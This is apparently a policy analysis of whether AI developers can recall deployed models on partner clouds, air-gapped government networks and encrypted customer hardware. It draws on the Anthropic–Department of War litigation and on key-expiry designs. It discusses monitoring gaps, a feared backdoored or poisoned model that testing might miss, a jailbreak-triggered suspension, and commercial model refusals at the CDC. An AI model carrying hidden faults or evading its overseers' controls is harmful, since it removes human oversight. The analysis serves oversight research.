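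AWS's scans look for customers who break the rules, so they would probably miss a fault in the model itself, like GPT-4o's flattery. Anthropic runs the same model on its own platforms, so it would often notice such a fault there and could warn AWS. But if AWS loaded a model incorrectly or left out a filter, the fault would exist only on Bedrock, and Anthropic would have to learn about it from AWS or from customers.

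Anthropic sees more on the other two clouds. To use Fable 5 on Google Cloud, customers must accept an "Advanced AI Safety Addendum" and turn on sharing of prompts and responses with Anthropic, as Anthropic's terms require. In Foundry, Anthropic processes the traffic itself. When Claude runs on Azure, flagged content stays in Azure for Anthropic to review, while classifier scores and billing records go to Anthropic's systems.

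Many customers don't want their data to reach the developer. InfoQ (2026) quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, banned Anthropic's models in Foundry over concerns about where its data would go. Under Microsoft's documentation at the time, flagged data could leave Azure for review by Anthropic. Anthropic directs customers to Bedrock if they need AWS to be the only company processing their data, or if they must meet certain US government security standards. Customers with the most sensitive work therefore have good reasons to choose the copies that the developer can't monitor or switch off.

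### A right to withdraw and the means to do it

A contract may entitle a developer to have its model withdrawn, but someone with access to the machines still has to withdraw it. The published rules on Bedrock mostly concern the customer. AWS may suspend a customer's access to any model, or to all of Bedrock, if the customer breaks the applicable terms or ignores AWS's questions about its use. This power does not cover a faulty model whose users have done nothing wrong. To withdraw such a model, AWS would have to rely on the law or on its agreement with the developer. Cloud companies and developers rarely publish those agreements.

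Developers attach some conditions that apply to a model on any cloud. Anthropic has designated Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model". According to AWS (2026), this category carries extra rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever the model is offered. On Google Cloud, customers who buy on standard online terms also accept Anthropic's terms of service, so Anthropic can have a contract with customers whose requests it does not process. If one of them broke the terms, Anthropic might have the right to end that customer's use but still need Google to block the account.

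In Foundry, Anthropic can stop Claude at once, but it also bears more of the obligations. Microsoft's documentation calls Anthropic the seller and operator of Claude, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026), and Microsoft names Anthropic as the provider of the service-level agreement, which promises customers how reliably the service will run. If stopping the model breaches that agreement, Anthropic is responsible.

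Technical control matters most in the first hours or days after a developer finds a dangerous fault. Suppose Anthropic finds a fault that it considers dangerous and its partner considers trivial. In Foundry, Anthropic can stop the model first and argue about compensation afterwards. On Bedrock, it can point to its contract and, if AWS still refuses to stop the model, go to court. Even if Anthropic is certain to win, AWS's copies keep running until a judge acts or AWS gives in.

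Partner-run hosting helps recall in one way, because AWS can switch off its copies without the developer's agreement. If Anthropic refused to withdraw a dangerous model, a government could order AWS to stop serving it, although the order would not affect the copies Anthropic runs.

Microsoft has more rights to OpenAI's models than an ordinary reseller would. It runs the models on Azure itself, and in October 2025 the two companies announced that its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032. A company with its own copy of a model and a long licence could argue that it may keep selling the model after the developer pulls it, because the developer's decision to close its own API need not end the licence. An ordinary reseller would have little ground for doing so. OpenAI also sells models through Bedrock, where AWS denies model developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic,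 access to the deployment accounts.

### The June suspension on the partner clouds

Anthropic posted its suspension notice at 8:50 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), and AWS posted its notice at 9:26 pm. Anthropic's API was still responding to Willison's script more than an hour after Anthropic's notice and half an hour after AWS's, so neither time marks the actual cut-off. AWS wrote only that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access, and Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* repeated that wording the same day.

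AWS's next notice, at 2:13 pm on 15 June, stated that both models "remain unavailable for all users in all regions". AWS therefore carried out the government's order in under 69 hours. It probably took far less time, since The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reported on 14 June that Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Foundry and GitHub Copilot had all lost Fable 5 at once. But "at once" is too vague to show whether AWS took longer than Anthropic. Pingoru's log understates the length of the outage, because it marks the incident as resolved on 16 June, after three days and 16 hours, although the model stayed off for another two weeks.

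The other partners left even less of a record. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announce Fable 5 on 9 June but have no entry for its suspension or return. Microsoft Foundry's documentation now lists Fable 5 as running on Anthropic's infrastructure. If that was also true in June, Anthropic could have cut off Foundry's customers itself, and Microsoft may have had little to do.

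AWS also had unusually strong reasons to cooperate, since its parent company had raised the jailbreak with the government and the order was legally binding. The episode shows that a willing partner can withdraw a model within days. It doesn't show how a partner would respond if it doubted the fault or feared losing customers.

When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic planned to restore its own services on 1 July and the three partner clouds "as quickly as possible". Any delay on Bedrock was small. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) records Fable 5 answering a test request at 3:50 pm Japanese time on 1 July, which was 11:50 pm on 30 June in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Anthropic had restored global access by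 12:20 pm Eastern time on 1 July, more than nine hours after that test, so Bedrock may have come back first.

The return was patchy, though. In Classmethod's test, requests through Bedrock's US route succeeded, but the worldwide route returned errors and a newer Bedrock interface could not find the model. AWS now listed Fable 5 as active in five Regions, up from two on 10 June. About five hours later, APIYI's *claude-fable-5 Frequent 503s · Availability Still Weak* (2026) attributed frequent failures to a capacity shortage at Bedrock. APIYI resells access to the model, so it had an interest in blaming its supplier, but Classmethod had already seen errors on some routes.

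Vercel, whose AI Gateway passes customers' requests on to many models, also restored Fable 5 that day (Zheng, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*). Such middlemen add little difficulty to a recall if they hold no weights, because their service stops when the one behind it does, whether they cooperate or not.

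## Models installed on customer premises and air-gapped government networks

In June, AWS removed Fable 5 from Bedrock at Anthropic's request, which it could do because its staff had access to the machines. When a customer installs a model on its own machines, the developer has to ask the customer to remove it, and the customer may want to keep it running.

An air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet, is the extreme case. The weights, the program that runs them and the processors are all inside the network, so the model works without any contact with its developer, and no outside command can stop it. Somebody with a login has to switch it off by hand, and anybody who wants a different version has to carry the new file in. The developer sees no prompts, answers or error reports, so it learns of a fault only if the customer reports it. The customer may therefore have to detect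 the fault, decide whether to withdraw the model and carry out the withdrawal.

To regain control, the developer would need both a connection and an account with the authority to act, and Anthropic lacks such an account even on Bedrock.

Companies and governments buy models to run on their own premises largely to keep their data in-house. Cohere and Mistral both sell language models that a bank or a manufacturer can run on its own servers. Google offers Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, which puts Google's cloud software in the customer's data centre and can run without an internet connection. OpenAI has put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. In each case the weights are stored on hardware at the customer's site. A developer may be able to encrypt them or make a licence key expire, but it can't get physical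 access to the machine without the owner's permission.

A contract still gives the developer some leverage. A bank that ignored a notice of withdrawal could be using the software without a licence, and the developer could sue. A defence ministry is much harder to pressure, as Anthropic found in 2026.

### What Anthropic handed over with Claude Gov

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national-security customers. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review. A lawsuit between the company and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) later made the details of the arrangement public. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern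 District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August.

Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it gives the model to the Department or one of its main contractors. The Department and outside cloud companies then test the model by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its behaviour with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic responds to questions and requests during the tests but does not run or supervise them.

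The weights of a model in service do not change by themselves, and Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model. Nor can it send out a patch, as a maker of ordinary software would. To change how Claude Gov behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Department has to test and approve before it replaces the old one. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault, it could warn the Department and offer a replacement, but the faulty model would stay in use until the Department or a contractor took it down.

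Anthropic can also see very little of how Claude Gov is used. On the commercial version of Claude, its safeguards monitor live traffic and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the only live safeguard is a program that gives each prompt a risk score. The program can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores.

The usage policy for the Department's work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin's order describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic cannot directly see what the Department does with the model, and it cannot enforce the policy by technical means. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to sift through Americans' messages, Anthropic would have found out only if someone told it, and could then have complained or gone to court.

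In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. When Anthropic heard about the refusals, it worked with its partners and the government to get the agency a model that suited its work. Anthropic can do less on a classified network, where the customer would have to install any similar fix.

Most of these facts come from written declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public-sector work. Anthropic wanted to look powerless in this lawsuit, so its word alone would be weak evidence. But the Department had the models on its own systems, was auditing them for malicious or unintended intrusions, and had a strong reason to disclose any back door it found. It offered no evidence against the declarations and eventually stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with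 a model in service.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the Department's AI platforms. The Department told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and accept a clause letting the Department and its contractors put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without a human, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

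On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every Department contract for AI services, instructing the Department to include an "any lawful use" provision in each.

Such a clause removes one form of recall, the restriction of particular uses. The vendor can no longer forbid a lawful task because it thinks the model is bad at it or the task is wrong. The clause does not obviously oblige the vendor to leave a broken model in service, so a developer could accept every lawful use and still try to withdraw a model that had started to invent map coordinates. An irrevocable licence would go further, because the customer could lawfully keep running its copy after the developer had asked for it back. A developer that hosted the model could break such a promise by withdrawing access and argue about damages later. But the licence is its only control over a static copy on the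 customer's machines, so if that licence were irrevocable, the developer would have no way to recall the model.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the Department. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept the clause by five o'clock on 27 February, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later.

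### The fear of an off switch

The Department's technical case consisted of a four-page memorandum written on 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had also been negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could "disable its technology" or alter the model's behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the Department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

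Michael later described two incidents as background. He said that in December, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to it.

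Michael's fear would have been quite reasonable if the Department had been sending its requests to Anthropic's own API. A company that hosts a model can cut off a commander who depends on the model, and in June Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its customers within five hours of a government order. But Anthropic had delivered the Department's model as a file and had no way to access it afterward, so it did not have the power Michael feared.

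The government gave up this argument in stages. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk in new versions of the model. When it argued for summary judgment, the government said that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". It was now concerned that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned model, with hidden limits or faults that testing would not catch.

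This second fear is harder to dismiss. Static weights protect the customer from later interference, but they also preserve whatever the developer trained into them. Nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will act in every situation, and tests with realistic prompts could miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Lin answered that the Department tests each model on the scenarios it has in mind, decides when to install new ones, and had produced no evidence that its tests were inadequate. Her answer was enough to decide the case, but it does not prove that the tests would catch a well-hidden fault. She also pointed out that many other suppliers of military software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update.

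### The California ruling

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The California case concerned section 3252 of the law on the armed forces. That section's definition of a supply-chain risk covers sabotage of a national-security system by "an adversary", the malicious addition of unwanted functions, and any act that would "otherwise subvert" the system.

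Lin held that the statute is aimed at covert acts and hacks. Anthropic had stated its conditions openly, and a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting on a contract term or asking awkward questions. She found that the Department could have bought its AI elsewhere, with Anthropic's help, and had not explained why that would be inadequate. She also found that the technical basis for the designation was mistaken. Anthropic could have explained this beforehand, but the Department gave the company no notice of its concerns and no chance to reply.

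The government's own conduct also weakened its case. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he declared it a danger. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin concluded that the designation's real purpose was to punish Anthropic for criticising the administration, in violation of the First Amendment. She set the designation aside but left the Department free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

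### How training became "manipulation"

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Its case concerned section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The section's definition applies to "any person" and lists sabotage of a product, the malicious addition of unwanted functions and the extraction of data, followed by the words "or otherwise manipulate".

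| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Last item in the definition's list | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Designation | Set aside | Upheld |

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under that definition, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its reasons, because the training determines how Claude works. Katsas called this manipulation a "certainty" and not just a risk, while accepting that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", as quoted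 in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

The majority worried that a military system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when the Department needed it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". This can be reconciled with Lin's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means. Anthropic cannot enforce the policy on a model that the Department has already installed, but it can train the next model to refuse prohibited uses.

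Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The majority did not rely on the abandoned claim about an off switch. If Lin's account is right, "push" is misleading for Claude Gov, because a new version goes into service only after the Department has tested and approved it. The court also cited refusals of government requests, but the law firm notes that Anthropic had later resolved those problems. The known example, at the CDC, involved the commercial model, so it is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a war.

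Anthropic had also argued that Hegseth could have chosen a milder measure. The majority accepted his preference for a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of every system that used Claude, the National Law Review reports. The majority also found no violation of the First Amendment, because the Department had acted over the contract dispute and not Anthropic's public advocacy.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. In her opinion, "otherwise manipulate" must be read in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. The majority's reading would make those earlier words largely redundant, since almost any saboteur also manipulates the product.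 She warned that a contractor who openly enforces a lawful restriction would now have to give in to the Secretary or risk being labelled a national security threat.

Henderson has the stronger argument, at least on the wording of the definition. Every developer arranges and controls how its model works, so if "manipulate" means no more than that, every trained model meets this part of the definition. The majority's strongest reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in this statute and "an adversary" in the older one, which suggests that it wanted this one to reach further. But a law can apply to any person and still require that the person do something underhanded.

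### When the power to recall becomes a supply-chain risk

The National Law Review argues that the ruling has consequences well beyond Anthropic. A company that sells software as a service can cut off a customer who does not pay. On the majority's reading, the government could treat that ability as a risk that the company will "deny" it access. It could likewise treat a developer's ability to send out updates as a risk that the developer will "manipulate" the product. Developers use these same ordinary commercial powers to withdraw or modify hosted models.

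No court has yet applied the statute to a developer solely because it could cut off service. The D.C. Circuit ruled on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude. The Secretary must also find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the court deferred to the Secretary on both conditions, so they offer developers limited protection. A developer that hopes to sell to the Pentagon now has a reason to hand over a static copy of its model and keep no ability to shut it off. Doing so did not protect Anthropic, because the majority objected to the restrictions in the model's weights.

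*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute's response to the California decision, takes the Department's side. It argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. An army cannot easily plan around a tool whose maker may object while it is in use. Any recall power creates the same uncertainty, including for hospitals and banks, because customers can be sure the developer will never interfere only if it can't recall the model.

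Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same panel or by the full court (en banc). Its petition argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a narrower purpose. On 18 November the government asked the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. But the ruling may cover most software sold to the government. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the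 case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department as Anthropic was losing the Department's business. OpenAI has described the deal as cloud-only, with a safety layer that OpenAI runs. Amodei called that layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked and that the California court quotes. He was writing about a competitor on the day his own company lost the Pentagon's business, so his judgment needs independent support.

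"Cloud-only" rules out a copy on a drone, for example, but, as with Bedrock, it doesn't determine who can switch the model off. That depends on who runs the machines and whether OpenAI's staff can change the filters without the customer's approval. If they can, OpenAI kept far more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. It could tighten a filter in an afternoon, which is close to what Michael said he feared from Anthropic. Otherwise, the safety layer is another static component that the Department accepts or rejects when it installs the system.

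Either way, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning applies to OpenAI. A filter that stops a model from doing a lawful task also controls how the product works, so under the majority's definition, OpenAI manipulates its product whenever the filter blocks such a task. The Department could in principle invoke the same statute in a future dispute, though for now it evidently trusts OpenAI more.

### The customer's removal order

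On 5 March the Department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, and extended the ban to defence contractors. The Department could issue this order because it and its contractors held the installed copies.

Civilian agencies had moved much faster. On 27 February the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude "effective immediately", and the General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI platform for federal agencies. The Department of Homeland Security set up firewall blocks. By the end of the following week, Treasury had removed all Anthropic models from its systems. These agencies mostly had to cut off access to a tool, whereas the Department had built Claude into other systems and Hegseth wanted a "seamless transition".

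The 180 days were more than 900 times as long as Anthropic took to withdraw Fable 5 after the government's written order. This comparison somewhat overstates how much faster hosting makes a recall, because the 180 days were a deadline and included time to find replacements. The Department could presumably have shut down an individual copy in minutes if it had believed the copy was dangerous. It kept using models from a company it had called hostile, which suggests it did not consider them dangerous.

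Even a customer with full custody may have trouble finding everything it wants to remove. The National Law Review warns contractors that Claude may be embedded in another company's software or run an accounting tool that supports federal work only indirectly. Some contractors may drop Anthropic's products altogether because they can't separate the uses that support federal work from those that don't.

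The deadline fell on 1 September, but by then the litigation had made its status unclear. Lin blocked the measures in her case on 26 March but did not require the Department to keep using Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the Department's wartime needs against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Clearinghouse also records that the Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. In California, however, the government argued that nobody had yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.

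Anthropic had offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier. Hegseth announced that the company would keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. If Anthropic had ignored the threat and told the Department on 28 February to stop using Claude at once, the installed copies would have kept running until somebody at the Department or one of its contractors turned them off.

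## Encrypted weights and expiring keys on machines the developer does not own

A developer could keep some control over a copy of a model on a customer's machine by encrypting the weights and requiring a key that expires. The machine would need a fresh key from the developer every day or every month to keep using the weights. To recall the model, the developer would stop sending keys, and the model would stop when the last key expired, even if the customer's staff did nothing.

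Encryption protects the weights in storage, but the machine has to decrypt them to run the model, because methods of computing on encrypted numbers are not yet practical for AI at scale, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). An administrator of an ordinary server can read its memory and could copy the decrypted weights. *Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, whose memory even the operating system cannot read.

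### How the key reaches the weights

Anthropic wrote that paper with a security company now called Irregular. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a similar design. The two agree on these steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers the file. The customer can keep it on ordinary disks, since it is useless without the key.
2. The customer's machine starts an enclave and loads a program that the developer has approved. The program contains no secrets, and its job is to load and run the model.
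3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and its settings, and signs a report of the result. This is *remote attestation*. In NVIDIA's design the report also has to include a random number that the key server has just issued, so nobody can reuse an old report.
4. The key server compares the report with a list of approved hardware and software. If everything matches, it sends the key in a form that only this enclave can read.
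5. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the model starts to answer requests.

The customer can't easily forge the report, because NVIDIA fuses the signing key into the chip during manufacture and never exposes it to software. If the customer alters the program, its fingerprint changes and the customer doesn't receive the key that decrypts the weights. A developer could therefore put a filter inside the program that the customer could not remove without losing access to the model.

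The developer could use the same machinery to force a modification. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* puts the model's developer in charge of retiring old keys when a new version arrives. On the Pentagon's networks, by contrast, the customer decides when a new version of Claude Gov replaces the old one.

### Why the key has to expire

Refusing to release a key does not stop a model that is already running. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* states that when the developer disables a key, decryption fails "during boot or startup". A running machine already has the weights in its enclave's memory, and NVIDIA's procedure has no step after startup that requires the machine to request the key again. A server could therefore keep running a recalled model for six months if nobody restarted it in that time.

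To make recall dependable, the program in the enclave would also have to erase the weights and stop unless a new key arrived before a deadline. The customer could not delete this rule, because it would be part of the approved program.

The program would also need a trustworthy way to check whether the deadline had passed. A connected machine can get the time from the developer's server, but on an air-gapped network the owner controls the clocks. The program could instead limit the amount of computation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences for chips that expire after a set number of operations. A similar limit on a model would stop a heavily used copy sooner than an idle one, which suits a recall quite well because the heavily used copy can do more harm.

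It also matters where the key server is. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places:

- **The cloud company's own key service** is the most convenient, but the cloud company could bypass the rules and decrypt the weights.
- **A machine that belongs to the developer** keeps the decision in the developer's hands, though the developer has to build the server and defend it.
- **Inside the enclave** is the safest place against theft, because the key never leaves protected memory, and it is in effect what the think tank RAND requires for the most dangerous models.

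But if the key is made and kept inside the enclave, the developer has no key to withhold. It would have to add a separate rule requiring the enclave to get regular permission from outside. A developer could therefore follow the best advice on preventing theft and still be unable to recall the copy.

### A day or a month

If keys last 24 hours, a copy that renewed just before the order keeps running for another 24 hours, and one that was about to renew stops almost at once. If renewals are spread evenly over the day, the average execution lag is 12 hours. An air-gapped site might instead load 30 days of keys at a time, carried in by hand, which raises the lag to as much as 720 hours, and 360 on average. Dividing the month into thirty daily keys doesn't shorten the lag if the courier delivers all thirty together, because the developer can refuse only the keys it has not yet handed over.

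The worked example in the first section had 1,000 copies, of which 100 ran on closed networks and took 30 days to switch off by hand. Detection took 48 hours and the decision 6. If those 100 copies had used expiring keys, the worst cases would have been:

| Longest run without renewal | Exposure per outside copy | Total for 100 outside copies | Share of exposure from all 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
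| 30 minutes | 54.5 hours | 5,450 copy-hours | 10% |
| 24 hours | 78 hours | 7,800 copy-hours | 14% |
| 30 days | 774 hours | 77,400 copy-hours | 61% |

In the worst case, 30-day keys do no better than the customers did by hand, but they make 30 days the maximum, whereas a customer without them might never act. Shortening the keys to 24 hours removes 90 percent of the outside copies' exposure. Shortening them further to 30 minutes removes only another 2,350 copy-hours, or 4 percent of what remains across all 1,000 copies, because most of the remaining exposure comes from the two days before anyone noticed the fault.

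Expiring keys do little about those two days. In the design that NVIDIA recommends for customers' premises, the developer sees neither the inputs nor the outputs. The key server's log can show which machines requested a key, when, and for which version. This gives the developer a useful inventory of copies, but no record of the model's outputs.

Short-lived keys also make the service fragile. The enclave receives no key whether the developer refuses a renewal or a cable is cut. So however long a copy can run without contact, its owner can keep it running for that long after a recall by blocking the developer's messages. A hospital whose connection failed for an hour would lose the model under a 30-minute limit but might not notice under a 24-hour one. At an air-gapped site, a courier who arrived on the thirty-first day would find the service already down, even though nothing was wrong with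 the model. If the developer's key server failed for longer than a key lasts, every customer's copy would stop, including those of customers who had bought their own hardware to avoid depending on the developer's servers.

### What vendors sell

One version of Gemini for customers' own hardware has the nearest thing to an expiring key in a shipped product. Google Cloud requires a particular Dell server with eight NVIDIA processors. The customer buys the server, and a Google technician sets it up. The server exchanges a regular signal, or heartbeat, with Google over the internet. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the server's secure enclaves shut down until it resumes.

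Google presents the heartbeat as a check against tampering, and its documentation does not mention recall. But if Google deliberately stopped answering the heartbeat, the model would presumably stop running in about half an hour, on a machine Google does not own. The documentation lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly old model. NVIDIA announced in May 2026 that Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on newer Dell servers, also with confidential computing.

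Google Cloud also offers an air-gapped version of its on-premises system, where an internet heartbeat is impossible. In April 2026 the cloud company Cirrascale announced a sealed, air-gapped Gemini appliance. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, described the safeguards in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The model exists only in memory that empties when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the machine, it shuts down, records the violation and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To get a new version, the customer briefly connects the machine over a private line. If the customer never allows outside connections, Cirrascale replaces the whole server.

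Driggers was selling the product, which was not yet on general release. Even by his account, the safeguards respond to tampering and loss of power, not to an expiry date, so a customer who left the sealed machine plugged in and untouched could apparently keep using a model after Google had withdrawn it.

Other developers are doing the same. The security company Fortanix sells a service that releases keys only after both the main processor and the graphics processors pass attestation. ElevenLabs uses it to put its voice models on customers' servers. SpaceXAI plans to offer Grok on Dell machines, according to Techzine's *Dell announces AI Factory expansions at Dell Technologies World*. The slowdown seems small. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, measured up to 98 percent of normal inference performance, but that is a best case.

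Anthropic has published a design with Pattern Labs, which it described as research into protecting weights and users' data, but it has been less visible in selling models to run on customers' machines. In May 2026, when Dell listed the developers bringing models to its customers' premises, ServeTheHome asked where Anthropic was. The California court found that Anthropic cannot shut down Claude Gov, which implies that those copies have no expiring key.

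Vendors mostly advertise confidential computing as a way to keep information secret. NVIDIA argues that a hosted API protects the developer's property, that open weights protect the customer's data, and that confidential computing protects both. A developer that wanted the power to recall a model could use the same technology, but it would have to add a rule that keys expire unless renewed and get customers to agree to it.

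### Licences enforced by the chip

Some researchers propose putting the expiry in the processor. Under *offline licensing*, a chip does a fixed amount of work and then shuts down or slows until its owner obtains a new licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) sets out a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to the chip's built-in software. It estimates that existing chips could support this within a year if they have certain common security features, including one that stops an owner from reinstalling an older version of the software that required no licence.

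The 2024 design is meant to stop unregulated training of dangerous models, not to let developers recall their own, and a regulator would issue the licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the idea a "pause button" for governments or international bodies. It suggests delivering licences digitally or on physical media, so the scheme could cover air-gapped machines, but says a law or treaty would probably have to require manufacturers to build it in.

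A chip licence would be a blunter control than a model key, because refusing one would also stop everything else the customer runs on that chip. But refusing a licence would also stop a stolen or openly published model, as long as the model ran on licensed chips. A developer cannot do that by withholding the key to its own encrypted file.

### What the owner of the machine can do

All of this depends on the enclave staying secure while the customer has the machine in its own building. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* expressly excludes physical attacks and side channels, which leak information through things like timing or power use, from what its design protects against. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, lists similar remaining risks in the *Security Model* for its encrypted service. NVIDIA's documentation does not support VentureBeat's stronger claim that even physical possession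 of the Cirrascale appliance gives no access to the model.

Researchers have published attacks that break protections of this kind on machines in their physical possession. Other studies have found gaps without breaking the protections. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's version presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, concluded that it secures most of the data but not always the information around it. NVIDIA's proprietary components also make the system hard for outsiders to check.

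*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* argues that an attack which works on one chip may be too expensive and unreliable to repeat on thousands. This is a good defence of chip licences for training, which needs thousands of chips, but it doesn't help a developer protect weights. An owner who extracts them from a single machine has an ordinary file that never expires and runs on any suitable hardware.

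A recall also leaves the encrypted file behind. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that someone may store encrypted weights until a way to decrypt them appears, such as a leaked key. A developer recalling a dangerous model would want to destroy the old key as well as refuse to release it.

How well an expiring key works depends on the customer. A bank that is slow to act on a recall, or would rather not lose a useful tool, is unlikely to breach its contract by attacking its own server, so an expiring key would probably end its access. A state agency with its own hardware laboratory might well succeed in extracting the weights.

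### Customers who refuse an off switch

The agency might also refuse to buy the model. Driggers told VentureBeat that financial firms have "got to be the one who determines where everything is", and a key whose expiry the developer controls takes away part of that control. The Pentagon would object more strongly, because a daily key for Claude Gov would have given Anthropic the off switch that Emil Michael feared. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which gives a developer that wants military customers even more reason to leave out the expiry.

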